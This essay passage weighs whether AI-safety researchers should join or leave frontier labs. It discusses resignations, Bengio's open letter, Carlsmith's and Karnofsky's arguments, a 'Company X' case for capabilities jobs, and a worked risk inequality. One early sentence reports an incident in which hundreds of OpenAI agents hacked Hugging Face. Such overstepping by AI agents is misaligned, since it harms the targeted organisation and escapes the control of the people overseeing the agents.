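In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning about the race to build more powerful AI. Others had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the companies might be racing towards catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

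Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier and was about to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's, in which hundreds of agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, but Benton thought this was partly luck. Many safety researchers felt trapped between stopping, which would let less conscientious people take their place, and carrying on, which might mean taking part in enormous harm.

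Benton wanted companies to be able to limit the pace of progress together. Even holding it at its current rate might be a win. The technical tools seemed achievable, but political will was missing, and companies that agreed to limits could face antitrust claims. Benton doubted that political will would come while outsiders could not see what the companies were doing. A company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. METR offered a chance to show that independent checks were possible.

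This doesn't imply that safety work inside Anthropic is useless. Benton was choosing where to work next, and outside reviewers depend on people inside, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. Safety employees can help reviewers by arguing for giving them more access, and reviewers can help those employees by using it well.

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, went further in an open letter to researchers that October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He acknowledged real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he did not think safety teams were slowing the race enough, since their work sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the argument that America must get to self-improving AI before China, and each company's belief that it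 alone would use such AI morally. He also wrote from experience, having played down the risks for years because he wanted to believe that his life's work could do no harm.

Bengio had an interest too, since he was competing with the companies for the same researchers. His letter invites people to join efforts such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, which had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. His warning about motivated reasoning is still a good one, and it applies to anyone whose job depends on thinking the job is worth doing.

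Karnofsky had already considered what would happen if people followed advice like Bengio's. He asked 80,000 Hours to imagine that everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies and from work on AI capabilities. He expected progress to slow slightly, because the remaining developers would pick up the investment and much of the talent. He wanted AI to slow down, but thought these people's absence would make things worse on balance. He agreed that you should change your behavior if everyone would be better off when people like you did so, as with littering. But he didn't think the developers who ignored the risks reasoned as he did, so his leaving would not mean that they left too.

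This is in some tension with the recruiting argument. If worried researchers are good enough to give Anthropic an advantage, losing them should hurt. Karnofsky could reply that their leaving would hurt Anthropic far more than the industry, so it would mainly change which company was ahead. On that view, the departures would do the most damage to whichever company was most careful.

Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) is the fullest account of why a worried person might join a lab anyway. It came out eleven months before Bengio's letter. Carlsmith had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, mostly studying AI risk, before he left to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He thought the work suited his background, and he wanted to see first-hand what he had been writing about from a distance. He was not certain he was right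 to go, and he pointed out that most of the danger may come from AIs that disobey such a document, however well it is written.

Carlsmith was as pessimistic about the risks as Bengio. He put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and thought Anthropic might well play an important part in that. He believed no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence was that someone else might do it anyway. Yet a world without Anthropic seemed worse to him. He also thought people could do good safety work even at a company that was harmful overall, and that an AI company could help restrain AI, for instance by sharing credible evidence of danger.

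He had several reservations about joining.

- Too many safety researchers might already be at Anthropic, where they could come to think alike and be missed elsewhere. Carlsmith thought this a real problem and accepted that he was adding to it.
- He might speak less freely. He agreed with Anthropic that it would approve what he wrote about his work there, and that he could otherwise publish on AI as long as he spoke only for himself. If this didn't work in practice, he would see it as a strong reason to leave.
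- Owning shares might bias him. When a reader objected, Carlsmith said that he would accept them for now, partly for what he could donate and partly for his own security and freedom, and might give them up later. He was unsure what the general rule should be. Paying safety staff the same amount in cash would remove the conflict, but expecting them to give up their shares for nothing would make safety jobs less attractive than capabilities jobs.

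Bengio and Carlsmith agree about much of this, including the danger, the competitive pressure and the need for outside restraint. They disagree about whether safety-minded people should assume the race will go on without them. Carlsmith and Karnofsky think it probably will, so the best such people can do is often to make one of the leading developers safer. Bengio thinks this belief helps keep the race going. He quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who had resigned themselves to the race and concentrated on trying to make their own work as safe as possible.

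Nobody has tested what a mass departure would do. Karnofsky's prediction is plausible for the speed of research, since companies can replace most individuals, but it leaves out much of what Bengio hopes for. People who left could build up alternatives like LawZero, and their departure might persuade politicians to act. One person's resignation would have much less effect, and anyone considering it can ask Benton's narrower question of whether they would be more useful outside. The answer may well be no for a security engineer whom the company could not replace, but it could easily be yes for one more alignment researcher on a crowded team.

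## Jobs that help a lab succeed, including capabilities work

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky covered AI company jobs outside safety and security in one short passage. Some of these jobs are in capabilities research, which makes models more powerful. Others are in areas such as law, recruiting and sales, and many of those need no technical skill. When he talked to Wiblin that July, he grouped policy work with safety and security, so the remaining jobs were those that simply help the company succeed.

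Karnofsky called it "somewhat debatable/tricky" to take a job that helps a careful lab succeed, such as capabilities work. Some people think it does more harm than good, because it helps companies build dangerous AI before the world has prepared for the risks. He considered this "a pretty reasonable take". He then gave the case in favour, but he introduced it with "You could argue something like" and put the argument in quotation marks, so the post does not go as far as advising people to do capabilities work at a careful lab.

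### The Company X argument

The case for these jobs concerns an unnamed Company X that might become a successful, careful AI project. The argument's premises are as follows.

1. X would handle powerful AI better than its rivals. It would deploy its systems more carefully, use them for alignment research and other work that reduces risk, and probably make other decisions wisely too.
2. This particular job makes X more likely to lead.
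3. The benefit of having X in the lead outweighs the harm of speeding up AI.

Karnofsky explains why it might be good for a cautious lab to exist even though it accelerates AI. But he never says what one more employee would add, which someone with a job offer also needs to know.

He said the argument depends on how X compares with other companies. X only has to be safer than whichever company would otherwise be ahead. Someone could therefore accept the argument even if they think every lab is reckless, or reject it despite admiring X because the runner-up is nearly as good.

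Helping the wrong lab succeed is worse than wasting one's time. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Karnofsky said that a company focused on profit and speed leaves everyone less time to work out what is going on. It also takes up expertise and money that someone else could have used well.

### Learning about AI and influencing the company

Karnofsky gave two further reasons for taking such a job, and neither depends on X winning. The simpler one is that people at AI companies learn a lot about AI, which may help them move to more useful work later. This is also true at careless companies, so it doesn't help someone choose between labs. The reason also matters little unless the person eventually moves, and Karnofsky thought leaving a successful career gets harder with time.

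The other reason is influence. Karnofsky suggested on Cold Takes that valuable employees who follow the company's decisions and speak up about them could change its leaders' incentives, presumably because the leaders would not want to lose them. He thought this was useful in combination with other reasons for taking a job, but generally advised against taking one mainly for influence.

OpenAI provided a test of this in October 2026, when it announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse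 the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

If the researchers are right, a company can remove critics and make the remaining staff more cautious about objecting. If OpenAI is right, the case is weak evidence about dissent, but it still shows that the employer decides what information employees may share outside the company. Someone in sales or capabilities research would be in a weaker position than these three, because they could not claim that dealing with safety evaluators was part of their job.

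The case supports Karnofsky's advice, because a company can choose to fire employees who joined mainly for influence, and they then lose that influence along with the job. But one case can't show that influence from inside usually fails, since the news covers firings and not managers who quietly change a plan after an engineer complains.

### Acceleration

Karnofsky's footnote refers readers to Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, for the view that these jobs do more harm than good. Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), published the same day as Karnofsky's *Racing through a minefield*, describes two responses to the fear that someone will build a machine that takes over the world and destroys humanity. One is to try to build a machine that takes over even earlier without destroying anything. The other is to try to stop anyone from building such machines, at least while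 it is unclear how dangerous they would be. Grace thought the second option was obvious enough to deserve at least some consideration. AI Impacts (2022) summarizes the essay as giving "18 or so reasons" why people dismiss slowing down, and why those reasons fail.

The Company X argument is a milder form of the argument for getting there first. Grace allowed that getting there first and slowing down could be complementary, and a careful company can lobby for a slowdown while it competes. But an employee whose job is to make the next model more powerful is working against a slowdown, even if the company lobbies for one.

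Wiblin told Karnofsky about another of Grace's images, from an article in TIME, in which people are standing on a frozen lake and the ice is so thin that if anyone starts running, everyone falls through. Karnofsky replied only, "Yeah. Interesting." Having careful runners in front helps in Karnofsky's minefield, but it wouldn't help on the lake, because the ice would break under a careful runner too.

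Karnofsky shared much of the worry about capabilities work. In his advice to companies on Cold Takes, he said the world would generally be better off if transformative AI took longer to arrive. He worried about attracting careless competitors and hoped that understanding of the risks would grow with time. He also thought safety standards and security were at as early a stage as alignment research. He found this lack of preparation especially frightening because transformative AI might be less than ten years away.

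A footnote to the same post gives reasons someone might want AI sooner. Someone who likes today's balance of power between countries might want AI to arrive before that balance gets worse. They might also worry that a delay would make the eventual change more sudden. If powerful AI arrived tomorrow, computing power would limit the number of copies, but in 50 years many people might be able to run many copies at once. Finally, speeding up AI might be worth it if it made a particular company more likely to succeed. Karnofsky called this "a valid consideration" and left it as a difficult trade-off.

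Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that slowing down would have been less valuable in the past, because people were not doing much with the extra time. By 2025, he said, there was a great deal of practical safety work to do, and he really wanted things to slow down. This makes capabilities work harder to justify, because losing a month matters more than it used to.

### People who back different labs

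In 2023, Wiblin pointed out that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each had supporters who wanted that company to lead, though only one could. If safety-minded people joined all three, they might speed up AI without giving the safest company any advantage.

Karnofsky called this "a genuinely really tough situation" but didn't think it refuted the argument. All three companies might be better than the alternatives, in which case helping any of them would be better than leaving the field to others. Or people's opinions might be partly right. He imagined 60% of people going to one lab, 30% to another and 10% to a third, and said this split was "still probably a good thing".

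The reply depends heavily on whether the most popular lab is the best one. If it is, and 100 people divide in the proportions he gives, it gains 30 more people than the next lab, but all 100 may be speeding up the field. If it is merely the most fashionable, or the best at recruiting, most of them are helping the wrong company. Wiblin suggested that someone could keep a public scorecard of the labs' safety practices and incentives, since job-seekers seemed to rely heavily on word of mouth. That would make the 60% who choose the most popular lab more likely to be right.

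The reply that all three labs are better than the alternatives is stronger, but it makes the choice between them less important. It would justify joining the second-best lab, but it also implies that moving from there to the best one might not achieve much.

### Would the others slow down?

Many people worried about AI see the race as a coordination problem, in which every company would slow down if the others did. On this view, anyone who helps a company compete is part of the problem, even if it is the nicest company.

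Karnofsky answered that most developers do not want to slow down, so the pace would change little if everyone who shared his fears withdrew. This also counts against Bengio's advice to leave. He told 80,000 Hours that the situation was like being in the wilderness with tigers trying to kill you, and that trying to kill the tigers would not betray anyone who was cooperating with you.

Karnofsky did not deny that people worried about AI speed it up when they work on capabilities. When Wiblin asked what would happen if Anthropic alone dropped out, he said progress would slow, mostly because its capabilities staff would stop doing that work.

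Wiblin replied that the coordination picture might once have been accurate. The labs in 2019 were OpenAI and DeepMind, and Anthropic followed in 2021. He said the leaders of all three were relatively anxious about AI at the time, so if one had slowed down, the others might have done the same. Since then, some of the companies had changed, and new ones had arrived that had no interest in the risks.

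Karnofsky agreed that this was "directionally true", and that a withdrawal ten years earlier would have slowed progress much more. But he thought the effect would have been moderate, because some people who said they cared about safety were not really thinking that way, and other people would probably have soon noticed what AI could do.

His concession matters for the Company X argument. If worried people helped build the early companies, and the success of those companies drew in careless ones, then some of today's competition results from earlier decisions to join. Karnofsky can answer that the careless companies would have come anyway, but nobody can test that claim.

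Wiblin also wondered whether the leaders of other companies might be more worried in private than in public. Karnofsky thought he knew fairly well what the big players said in different settings, and he thought almost nothing would change if everyone suddenly spoke honestly. He said he constantly told people how terrifying he found the situation, but it didn't seem to have much effect. He admitted he would be embarrassed if it turned out that everyone secretly wanted to slow down.

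The training slowdowns that Cotra noted at Anthropic and OpenAI are slight evidence against Karnofsky's view. Whatever the reasons for them, at least two leading developers will sometimes slow down. Bengio's call for researchers to leave depends on developers being more willing to slow down than Karnofsky expected.

Even if Karnofsky is right about the industry, his reply doesn't settle whether to take a particular job. If companies can easily replace people who leave, one capabilities researcher hardly speeds up AI, but also hardly helps X to lead, because X could easily replace that researcher too. A supporter of the Company X argument has to count replacements when working out both the harm and the benefit. The argument is strongest for people who would be very hard for X to replace and whose work stays inside the company. Someone who publishes a breakthrough that every lab can use may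 speed up AI a lot while helping X very little.

### What X would do with a lead

*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), posted in November 2026 on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and rationality, attacked the premise that X would handle AI better than its rivals. CA23 infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. On this reading, Anthropic would then pause and use up its lead on alignment research, before letting AI improve itself very rapidly and gambling on some decisive action to make the world safe. CA23 considers the strategy deeply flawed.

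The essay also gives reasons in Anthropic's favour: few other people have a complete plan for lasting safety, commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. According to CA23, the strategy might even be the best available if the risk of misalignment were negligible, but misalignment is Karnofsky's main worry.

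One of CA23's objections is that Anthropic will probably have less than a month's lead to use up. The Company X argument depends on that lead. Karnofsky thought a lead of a few months could be worth centuries of research, and even a few weeks might be valuable if AI systems work fast enough. But a company whose rivals are three weeks behind can't stop for long without losing the lead that was supposed to justify the race. A supporter could argue that more talented people should therefore join and lengthen the lead, but they would also make AI arrive sooner.

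CA23 is harshly critical of the strategy, but it ends with recommendations for both Anthropic and its individual employees on how to improve the company's effect on the world. Separate recommendations for employees only make sense if they have some influence of their own, which Karnofsky also believes.

Ten days earlier, in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) asked whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you think you can do it more safely than the competition. So8res had no confident answer, but argued that anyone who does this has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. So8res also criticised Amodei for changing the subject in September when a television interviewer asked whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans.

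This adds a condition missing from the Company X argument, that X would have to use its position to help end the race as well as to run it carefully. Anthropic has supported some AI regulation, and Karnofsky says openly that he would prefer a pause. Whether the company is seriously trying to end the race matters a lot for an employee in sales or capabilities research, whose own work does nothing to end it.

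### A worked example

The following illustration is not Karnofsky's. It puts the three premises into one inequality. Taking a job at X reduces the risk of catastrophe on balance if

p × d > t × h

where

- p is how much the job adds to the chance that X leads
- d is how far the risk of catastrophe falls if X leads instead of a rival, in percentage points
- t is how many months sooner powerful AI arrives because of the job
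- h is how much risk each lost month adds, in percentage points.

If the job raises X's chance of leading by one in 10,000 (p = 0.0001), and X in the lead would lower the risk by 10 points, the job lowers the risk by 0.001 points. If the job also brings powerful AI forward by a thousandth of a month, or about 44 minutes, and each lost month adds half a point of risk, it raises the risk by 0.0005 points. The job would then do twice as much good as harm. The table shows how the result changes with different numbers.

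| Assumptions | Gain (points) | Cost (points) | Effect of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.001 | 0.0005 | Helps |
| X is only 5 points safer | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | None |
| X is only 3 points safer | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | Harms |
| The job speeds up AI three times as much | 0.001 | 0.0015 | Harms |
| A replacement would have done 90% as much for both X and the speed of AI | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | Helps, but a tenth as much |

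Uncertainty about whether X is safer can also reverse the answer. Suppose there is a 70% chance that X is 10 points safer than its rival and a 30% chance that it is 10 points more dangerous. X is then only 4 points safer on average, and the job does harm. With these numbers, someone would have to be more than 75% sure that X is the safer company for the job to help.

Nobody can measure d or h, because both compare the chances of a catastrophe in futures that have not happened. Measuring p would require running the race again without one employee. The acceleration, t, is a little easier to estimate for a whole company. The AI Futures Project used its model to estimate the effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay at two or three days, which suggests that 44 minutes is a lot for one ordinary employee. But that estimate is also a forecast, and if t is too high in the example, p may be too.

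A job that passes the test may still not be the best one available. The net benefit in the first row is 0.0005 points, and the same person might reduce the risk by more, and accelerate AI development less, in a security team, a government department or an organisation like METR.
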